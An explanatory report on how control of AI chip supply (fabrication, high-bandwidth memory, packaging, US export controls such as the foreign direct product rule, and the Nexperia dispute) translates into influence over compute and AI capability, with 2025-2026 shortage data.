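# How control of chip supply becomes influence over computing capacity, cloud services and AI capability

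## The chain from chip factories to AI services

AI chips are the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence models. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants depend on them, usually on thousands working together in a data center. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, demand has outrun supply, and governments now treat access to them as a matter of national strategy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the policy several times. It restricts them through export controls, which are laws that require a government license before certain goods, software or services go to certain buyers.

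Such policies rest on the claim that a country able to stop the supply of AI chips has power over everyone who needs them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, gives part of the reasoning in *What you need to know about AI chips*. It argues that who makes the chips, who can buy them, and whether there is enough electricity to run them shape which companies can build the most capable AI and which countries can support an AI industry. That argument is about industry. Power over other governments takes further steps, which are easier to see after following a chip from designer to customer.

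### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own. Engineers start from a list of requirements, turn it into a detailed model of the circuit's logic, and use specialized software to translate that model into a physical layout. For a leading chip, this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Engineers draw the layout for one manufacturing process, using technical data from the factory, so moving a finished design to a different manufacturer means redoing much of the work.

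Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. The foundry builds chips on wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimeters across. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Developing the coating leaves gaps in it, and etching removes the material under the gaps. The foundry repeats this cycle layer by layer to form the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

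Contamination or a small equipment fault at any step can ruin a chip. Manufacturers call the share of chips without defects the yield, and a foundry with the right machines but a poor yield can still produce few usable chips.

Manufacturers then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic, but it would spend much of its time waiting for data without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. HBM is a stack of memory dies with connections running vertically through the silicon. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on production as of late 2025.

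Joining the logic die to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. TSMC's method places the dies side by side on a thin base that carries signals between them. In Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, six memory stacks surround one large logic die, although IAPS notes that some versions ship with only five stacks switched on. Below, "AI chip" means the whole package. A country that can produce logic dies but cannot obtain HBM cannot make competitive AI chips, and the industry's total output rises only as fast as its slowest step.

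### From chip to service

Manufacturers mount the finished packages on circuit boards, put the boards into servers and stack the servers in racks. Each rack also needs ordinary processors, storage, power supplies, cooling, and fast network links so that chips training a model together can exchange data constantly. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven, and the building that houses it needs additional power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, put the world's AI data center power capacity at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips accounted for only 11.8 gigawatts of that.

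After delivery, a chip may sit idle until a building, grid connection or network switch is ready. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery. By late that year, it had cut the delay to weeks.

Once the chips are running, they add to compute, the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. For a leading model, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes little compute, but a popular service handles so many that inference can cost more than training. AI companies also use compute for research experiments that never become products.

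The owner of a data center can use its compute or rent it out. The largest owners are called hyperscalers, and most of them rent out computing as a business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts five in the United States: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they own most of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta train their models on chips they own, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, mostly rent theirs.

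Customers further down the chain face different risks depending on how they buy AI. Some rent chips in a data center, often in another country, and run their own software on them. Using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access. If the provider closes the account, these customers lose everything they run there. Many more customers send requests to a model that its developer runs, and pay for each use. They depend on both the developer and whoever owns the hardware.

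The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can download and run it. Published copies are hard to take back, so a government that wants to stop people from using the model has to restrict their access to the chips that would run it.

### How much compute there is, and what it costs

A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

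US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The two measures usually rank chips similarly, because a chip can generally process twice as many numbers when they are half as long. Both are calculated from a chip's specifications, so a chip with slow memory or poor network links will do less real work than its rating suggests. This matters when comparing chips from different makers.

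By the end of 2025 the world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million for the same date, based on an earlier snapshot of Epoch AI's data that apparently had incomplete sales for the last quarter. Of the 20 million, about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

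Epoch AI's *AI chips*, whose analysis runs to mid-2026, reports that total AI compute rose 2.6 times in a year. Stanford HAI's chart shows about 12.6 million H100-equivalents at mid-2025, which would put the total a year later at roughly 33 million. At that rate of growth, about three-fifths of all the AI compute ever sold was less than a year old. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has, but its share of the world total shrinks quickly.

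Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and excludes all other companies. Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output. Servers built for AI account for a large part of the spending. The research firm Gartner forecast in November 2026 that buyers would spend $528 billion on them in 2026 and $957 billion in 2027.

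Even companies with budgets this large cannot buy compute on demand. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). If the richest buyers have to wait, whoever decides which buyers are supplied first seems to have some power.

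### The argument in five premises

How much power is the question. In what follows, a supplier country is one that can withhold chips or compute, and a buyer country is one that depends on them. Set out in full, the argument from chips to power runs like this:

1. A country controls chip supply. It can decide who receives AI chips, or the inputs without which nobody can make them.
2. Chip supply fixes how much compute exists and who gets it.
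3. Compute fixes who can offer and use cloud services, meaning computing and AI models that customers reach over a network.
4. Compute decides AI capability, meaning what the models that a country can build or run are able to do.
5. The power to withhold chips or compute changes what others do.

Conclusion: a country that controls chip supply has influence over the countries that need AI.

The first premise usually rests on chokepoints, which are inputs that one country or coalition dominates and that buyers cannot soon replace. ASML's lithography machines are the standard example. The fifth premise requires distinguishing leverage from influence, which public debate often fails to do. Leverage is the loss that a supplier country can threaten, while influence is a change in behavior brought about by the threat or by an offer to lift it. A supplier can have a great deal of leverage and still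 gain no influence if the buyer country would rather take the loss than give way.

People who make the argument tend to prove one link thoroughly and assume the others, but each link needs its own kind of evidence. Trade law and the location of factories are relevant to the first link, but not to whether better-equipped developers build better models. One link can also fail while the others hold. A supplier country might firmly control the factories while a shortage of electricity, which it does not control, limits how much compute its customers can run. A buyer country that cannot import chips might rent the same chips in a third country, so the supplier would control sales without controlling use.

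Owners of large amounts of compute do not necessarily use it for advanced AI. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers of leading models together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding up a country's chips therefore gives only an upper limit on the compute available to its leading developers.

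The premises about cloud services and AI capability describe separate routes from compute to power, and a supplier country needs only one of them. A buyer country might use clever engineering to build excellent models with few chips, but still lack the compute to serve them to millions of users. It would then depend on foreign data centers for everyday use. Another buyer might have enough compute at home for ordinary services but too little to train a leading model. The supplier would then have no hold over that country's banks and hospitals, but might still be able to slow its most ambitious AI developers. Both routes depend on the first, second and fifth premises.

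The argument also depends heavily on how strongly one reads "controls", "fixes" and "decides". Hardly anyone disputes that chip supply affects compute, or that compute affects capability. But those weaker claims show only that a supplier country has some effect on other countries' AI, which might be a delay of a few months or a higher price. Chips are an instrument of foreign policy only if the stronger verbs are accurate, starting with "controls".

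## What it means to control chip supply

Control of chip supply by a country can mean any of four things. The factories may be on its soil. Its companies may own the factories, wherever they are located. It may have an input, such as a machine or a mineral, that factories elsewhere cannot operate without. Or its government may have the legal power to block a sale.

Each form of control over chip supply gives a different power. A government can inspect, close or seize a factory on its own territory, but it can't make the factory run without foreign parts and materials. An owner picks the directors and decides where to invest, within the laws of the country where the company operates. Whoever holds an essential input can halt production until buyers find a replacement. A legal ban is the easiest to impose, since it takes only a change of regulations, but a seller abroad will obey it only if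 it would lose more by disobeying than by obeying.

The four often belong to different countries. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore. Siemens, a German company, owns one of the three leading suppliers of chip design software, which is based in Oregon. ASML assembles its most advanced lithography machines in the Netherlands, with a light source that its subsidiary developed in California. In a dispute over any of these products, at least two governments could claim control.

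All four are mainly powers to stop things, and none lets a government obtain more chips at will. The companies usually decide which lawful customer to serve first. In 2026, TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more manufacturing capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs chips with Google.

### Who holds each stage

The table below follows an AI chip through production. The figures for fabrication and packaging come from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a policy brief by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The memory shares and the judgments about design software and materials come from the research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which compares China's strengths with those of the United States and its partners.

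| Stage | Leading countries | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD lead; Huawei leads within China |
| Design software | United States | US and allied companies hold a monopoly |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands | ASML is the only maker |
| Other advanced equipment, and materials such as photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) | Japan and the United States | US and allied companies hold a monopoly |
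| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | South Korea and the United States | SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market, Micron about 15% |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's method |

These entries sort companies by nationality. Sorting by location would give a slightly different picture, and the difference is growing. TSMC's first factory in Arizona now makes chips on its 4-nanometer process (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer). The company plans five more factories there as part of a $165 billion investment. Once they are running, the United States will have advanced factories on its soil, but the ownership and most of the know-how will remain Taiwanese. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so most leading AI chips will come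 from Taiwan for some time, and their supply will remain at risk from a war over the island.

Market share is only a rough guide to how much damage a supplier could do by withholding its products. ASML's machines have no substitute. Micron, the smallest of the three HBM suppliers, has just 15% of the market, and its customers could normally turn to the two Korean companies. But when all three have sold out, even Micron could do serious damage by stopping supply, because its customers could not buy the memory elsewhere.

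China is missing from the table because its strengths are in other parts of the supply chain. It produced 40% of the world's legacy chips, which are made with older processes, in 2025, and it is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 minerals that Rhodium Group classes as strategic. It is far behind in advanced chips. TSMC's capacity for processes below 7 nanometers is more than 11 times the combined 7-nanometer capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry.

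Legal power is harder to quantify. Any government can restrict exports from its own territory, as Taiwan briefly moved to do with chips for South Africa in 2025. The United States has gone much further and claims authority over what factories in other countries make and sell.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Export controls traditionally cover goods that leave a country, but US law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the governing text from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), claims jurisdiction over foreign products when controlled American content exceeds 25% of their value for most destinations, or 10% for a few. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American parts, because it depends on the technology used to make the product.

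The first version dates from 1959 and concerned shipments to Cold War adversaries. Officials rarely applied it for most of the next 60 years, according to Export Compliance Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a guide from a training company. The version that covers Huawei now stands in section 734.9 of the regulations. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a seller has to work through four questions:

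1. Does the product come from outside the United States? Unfinished wafers count as products too.
2. Did American technology produce it? There are two ways to qualify. The product may itself be the "direct product" of American technology or software on a specified list, such as a chip design that engineers drew up with American software. Or the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory, may be the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. It counts even if the manufacturer built it abroad.
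3. Is a listed company involved? The rule applies if the seller knows that a company with a particular mark on the US government's Entity List, a register of restricted organizations, will buy, handle or use the product. It also applies if the product will go into something that the company makes, buys or orders. Huawei carries this mark.
4. Does the sale need a license? If the answer to the first three questions is yes, the product falls under US jurisdiction. Separate provisions then determine whether the seller needs a license and how officials will treat the application.

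The rule's reach comes mostly from its definition of a major component. When a company asked in 2020 what "essential" meant, BIS replied in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that equipment on the specified list counts as essential if it plays a part in any stage of production, from engineering to quality assurance. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps, so one American inspection machine could be enough to bring a factory's output under US jurisdiction.

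### TSMC and Huawei in 2020

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from American suppliers but still let TSMC make the chips that Huawei designed. On May 15, 2020, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips. From that date, chipmakers needed a license to take new orders from Huawei and had until September 14 to deliver existing ones, as Caixin Global's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions* (2020) reported.

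Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions*. On July 16, 2020, before the US rule restricting these sales was final, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts on the company's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* that TSMC had taken no new orders from Huawei since May 15 and did not plan to ship it any wafers after September 14.

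The final version, issued in August, was stricter. The May rule had left Huawei free to buy chips that other companies designed. The new one covered any chip bound for Huawei from a factory that used the relevant American technology, "no matter from whose design." The bureau refused an industry association's request to exempt some older types of chips. Officials would review license applications with a presumption of denial, except for products that could support only mobile networks older than 5G, which they would consider case by case.

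The factory was in Taiwan and belonged to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. The United States could exert control only through a rule that applied because the factory used American equipment. It needed the rule because the equipment makers had already sold their machines and had little say in what TSMC did with them.

TSMC also needed to keep its equipment suppliers because it introduces a new process every two years or so and would need their future machines. An analyst on the July call asked whether it might build an advanced production line without any American content over the next five to ten years. Management answered that this would make technical progress extremely difficult and that the company was not attempting it.

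Obeying the rule also cost TSMC little. Even after accounting for the rule, the company expected its revenue to grow by more than 20% in dollar terms in 2020, because other customers were taking up the capacity that Huawei had left. This made it a fairly easy test of American power over a foreign company. A foundry with idle factories and no other buyers might have lobbied harder or looked for ways around the rule. The rule also depends on what the seller knows about the buyer, and TSMC-made dies later reached Huawei despite it.

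The bureau has since applied the method much more widely. In November 2024, the version for advanced AI chips covered shipments to a list of countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. By April 2026, it covered shipments to anywhere in the world. AI chips made in Taiwan and sold to a Dutch university are therefore under US jurisdiction, even if the sale needs no license.

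Other countries can write rules like this if they control an input that others need. In October 2025, China announced license requirements for magnets made anywhere in the world with as little as 0.1% Chinese-origin dysprosium or terbium. Nearly all magnets of the kind used in electronics contain one of these metals, and China refines almost the entire supply. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce such a rule in every case, but thinks that threatening to enforce it against chosen targets might be enough to influence other governments. China postponed the measure for a year under a trade truce with the United States.

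### Nexperia, a company with two governments

Nexperia makes simple, inexpensive chips for cars and industrial equipment, not AI chips. But the fight over the company since 2025 has separated the four kinds of control more completely than any dispute over AI chips so far.

Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe and sent many of them to China, where workers cut them up and packaged the chips. About 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

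In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a law for protecting essential supplies, citing concerns about how the company was being run and about Europe's access to chips. The following month, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, as a director of Nexperia. The court also placed nearly all the voting rights attached to Wingtech's shares under independent administration, as Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) recounts, so Wingtech still owned the company but no longer ran it.

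China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The Dutch authorities could remove a director in Nijmegen but could not get finished chips out of Dongguan, and carmakers began to worry about their supply. The European side of the company then stopped sending wafers to the Chinese side, so each side was withholding an input the other needed.

China's block was brief. In early November, *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce* (Chaiyaporn, 2025) reported that shipments were about to restart. The Dutch government suspended its order the same month, but the court's measures stayed in force.

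The break in wafer supplies had more lasting effects. Nexperia's Chinese operation started looking for other sources in the last quarter of 2025. Its top executive said it was in mass production with 12-inch wafers by August 2026, less than 11 months after the cutoff (China Daily, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). This is the company's own account in a state newspaper, but *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026), in a Taiwanese trade publication, also describes the Chinese operation as separating faster from the European factories.

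TSMC, by contrast, obeyed a foreign government because it needed American equipment and could not get the equivalent elsewhere. The Dongguan plant needed European wafers only until it found others, after which the Dutch side had little left to withhold. Nexperia's products rely on old manufacturing processes that many factories have mastered. A company that lost access to TSMC's most advanced processes or to Korean HBM could not expect to recover in 11 months.

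As of mid-November 2026, the dispute was far from settled. In July, China's commerce ministry said the two governments had agreed to help the companies reach a solution through consultation (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*), but the companies kept fighting in court. Wingtech had sued Nexperia in Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over the company. In August, Wingtech announced that the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech in the Dutch courts. It accuses the Chinese side of building a separate supply chain to compete with it, which Wingtech denies (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

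On November 11, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw the claims it filed in China in May and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), the company plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials running Nexperia now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. The officials deny any plan to divide the company. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech claims that the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations.

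In practice, much of that separation has already happened. In October, Nexperia complained that its Dutch management could not get financial information about its own Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026). Although Dutch law determines who runs the company in Nijmegen, China controls what leaves Dongguan.

### Is American control borrowed?

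The same could happen to the United States on a larger scale. Its rules govern AI chips from a Taiwanese foundry that uses Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. Rhodium Group points out that American dominance in advanced AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers, and on equipment and materials that often have a single supplier in Asia or Europe. On this view, US control depends on allies' cooperation, which they could withdraw by telling their companies to ignore American rules or by selling China the equipment to make its own chips.

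Chipmaking equipment offers the best evidence on whether allies will follow the United States, because doing so costs them a lot of money. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment.

Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML from shipping its most important machines, which use extreme ultraviolet lithography, to China since 2019. Agreement on other equipment took longer. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. Japan introduced license requirements for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September with controls on more of ASML's machines. Rhodium Group found that foreign toolmakers' sales in China grew very rapidly in 2023 and early 2024. Much of this equipment was for older kinds of chips that no country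 had restricted, but the delay also gave Chinese factories time to stock up.

The United States used regulation as well as persuasion to restrict exports of foreign lithography equipment. For one class of this equipment, its regulations drop the usual 25% threshold for controlled American content when the buyer would use the machine to make advanced chips. Any amount of that content then brings the machine under US jurisdiction, unless the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in September 2024 for two older ASML models that the American provision had covered, which kept the restriction the United States wanted but let the Netherlands issue the licenses itself.

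In December 2024, the United States added a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. The rule can cover a foreign machine merely because it contains a chip made in a factory that uses American technology, as almost every modern machine does. The United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but not South Korea, which had stayed out of the 2023 arrangement.

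South Korea has been less able to resist American controls than its market share would suggest. Its two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply most of the world's HBM, but American rules now ban HBM sales to China. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers have had to rely on stockpiles while Chinese memory makers try to catch up. Both Korean companies also run large memory factories in China, which need American permission to bring in new equipment. In 2025, the United States replaced their open-ended permission with annual approvals.

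American allies have mostly followed US restrictions on the most advanced equipment and memory, though often late and under pressure. US control over chip supply can fairly be called "borrowed" from these allies, but they hesitate to withdraw their cooperation because their companies need American parts and software as much as American chip designers need the allies' factories and machines. The United States has something closer to a strong bargaining position inside a coalition than to command of the supply chain, and it has to negotiate or make threats each time it wants a new restriction.

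Maintenance is the current test of control over chip supply. Lithography and etching machines deteriorate without regular servicing and spare parts. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service much of the equipment that Chinese factories have already bought. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use the reach of American law to force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict servicing and spare parts for export-controlled machines in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group expects that those machines would eventually fail if the bill became law and was enforced. It also warns that China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which equipment makers need.

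Congress is considering whether to use the year-end defense budget bill to compel allies to stop servicing the machines, according to Rhodium Group. Such a law would be useful only if the allies are unwilling to stop voluntarily and cannot safely ignore it.

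## How manufacturing capacity sets the amount of computing capacity

Even if a supplier country controls the flow of AI chips, the argument depends on a second premise, that this flow determines how much compute exists and who gets it. A good way to test this premise is to follow one batch of wafers into a data center, because any step on the way could limit the total compute.

### From wafers to megawatts

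The example below uses 10,000 wafers carrying the logic die of Nvidia's H100. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the die's area as 814 square millimeters and the chip's maximum power as 700 watts. The other figures in the middle column are round assumptions, and real values vary by chip and by month.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the wafers | 60 whole dies per wafer | 600,000 dies |
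| Discard the failures | 80% yield | 480,000 usable dies |
| Add memory | 6 HBM stacks per chip | 2.88 million stacks |
| Package the chips | 30 chips per packaging wafer | 16,000 packaging wafers |
| Switch them on | 700 watts per chip | 336 megawatts |
| Run the whole data center | 2.5 watts in total per watt of chip | 840 megawatts |

A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, equal to the area of 86 of these dies. Only about 60 usable dies fit, because the dies are rectangular, the wafer is round, and any die that overhangs the edge is useless.

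Yield is the least certain assumption. Engineers often estimate it as e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect per 10 square centimeters, a plausible rate for a mature process, only 44% of dies this large would be free of defects. Nvidia can still sell many of the others, because an H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die and the company can switch off a faulty one. At a yield of 50%, the same wafers would produce 300,000 chips and the data center would need 525 megawatts.

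Equipment affects yield too. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* attributes TSMC's improvement partly to extreme ultraviolet lithography. One exposure with the newer machines replaces about four with older ones, so there are fewer steps that could damage the wafer.

The 2.5 watts in the last row is Stanford HAI's world total for data center capacity divided by its total for the chips alone. The chip figure can be checked against The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which reports that the hardware in that count needed more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent.

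A finished chip needs a usable die, six memory stacks and a place on a packaging line, so whichever is in shortest supply limits output. If Nvidia had 480,000 usable dies but the memory makers delivered only 1.8 million stacks, it could finish 300,000 chips and the other 180,000 dies would sit in storage. Buying more logic wafers would not increase output.

Packaging once limited AI chip output. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 packaging wafers a month, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The table's batch of 10,000 logic wafers would have filled those packaging lines for a month or more, but it was less than a tenth of the monthly output in early 2024 of TSMC's 5-nanometer process family, which is used to make the H100.

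TSMC then added packaging lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that the packaging shortage was worst in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the main limit during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of this type of packaging that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding smartphone makers, but they were already buying nearly all the HBM.

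### The shortage of 2026

Logic wafers became scarce in late 2025. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70% of capacity early that year. CNAS reports that by the end of the year they were running near 100%, and sometimes above, because the company postponed maintenance and pushed machines past their planned output. These lines make the dies for Google's TPUv7 and for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

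AI chip companies can no longer get much more manufacturing capacity by outbidding phone makers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

Memory is short for a different reason. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so making more HBM means making less ordinary memory. Each generation of AI chip also carries more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and in December Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

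A new factory takes two to four years to build, so output in 2026 depends largely on decisions made from 2022 to 2024. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They had reason to be careful, because after the pandemic customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers that expanded to fill those orders ended up with idle capacity. Repeated gluts have also cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real.

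TSMC has expanded since then, but not enough. Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 works out to about 133,000 3-nanometer wafers a month. Capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still fell short of demand (TechNode, *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight*, 2026). In April, Wei said supply would not meet demand until 2027. In June he was speeding up construction (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026) and told shareholders that catching up would take "a long time" (Morales, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, 2026). In July he said the gap was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026).

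By September, TSMC's 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging lines were all still short of capacity, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). TechSoda's mid-year *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* gives a more optimistic forecast for packaging, with the shortfall shrinking from roughly 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, and ranks HBM as the tightest limit.

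Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the scarce product and benefit when customers believe they must order early. Rental prices are more convincing. An old chip normally gets cheaper as better ones arrive. But in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that some AI developers had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with around $2 in 2024.

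He expects factory buildings to limit new capacity through 2027, and ASML's lithography machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029. By his count, one gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, which together need around two million exposures to extreme ultraviolet light. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so producing a gigawatt of systems each year takes three and a half machines. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and might make slightly more than 100 by 2030. The world would then have about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them were used only for AI.

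Patel's figure for logic wafers per gigawatt is about five times what the H100 example implies. Rubin systems also contain central processors and network chips from TSMC, and newer processes tend to have lower yields, but different assumptions about power probably explain part of the gap. Converting wafers to gigawatts is useful for finding the tightest input but too rough for precise forecasts.

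### Allocation when the factories are full

TSMC's lines are all full, so it can give one customer more wafers only by giving another fewer. It does not allocate them on price alone. In June, Wei promised shareholders stable prices, although TechNode reported that 3-nanometer prices would probably rise 15% in the second half of the year. The company also reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI collapses.

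After Washington agreed to allow sales of H200 chips to China, Nvidia produced about 250,000 of them for Chinese buyers between January and early March 2026. It then reportedly stopped because Beijing had not yet approved the imports, and used the manufacturing capacity to make Rubin chips for American customers instead. Later in March, after Beijing had granted approvals, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that H200 production would restart.

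The two chips use different manufacturing processes and different generations of HBM, so a finished part for one can't be used in the other. But manufacturers can convert capacity for one chip into capacity for the other over a period of months, because TSMC's advanced processes share 85% to 90% of their equipment, and SK Hynix and Micron each use a single process to make the memory dies for both generations.

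The H200 competes more directly with the B200, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, because both use the same memory stacks. An H200 has six and a B200 has eight, so the stacks for 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that those B200s would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase output. Still, the same inputs can yield quite different amounts of compute, so manufacturing capacity sets a range for the world total, and the choice of chip design determines where in that range the total falls.

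CNAS argues that every chip sent to China means one fewer for the United States and its allies. That is a fair description of new production in 2026, but less clearly true of chips already in stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP found only weak evidence that exporting the unsold stock would take chips away from American buyers.

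A shortage of manufacturing capacity may hurt buyers of consumer electronics rather than AI companies. If Apple gives up wafers to AI chips, iPhone buyers are worse off. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some gaming chips by 30% to 40% so that the memory they use could go to AI.

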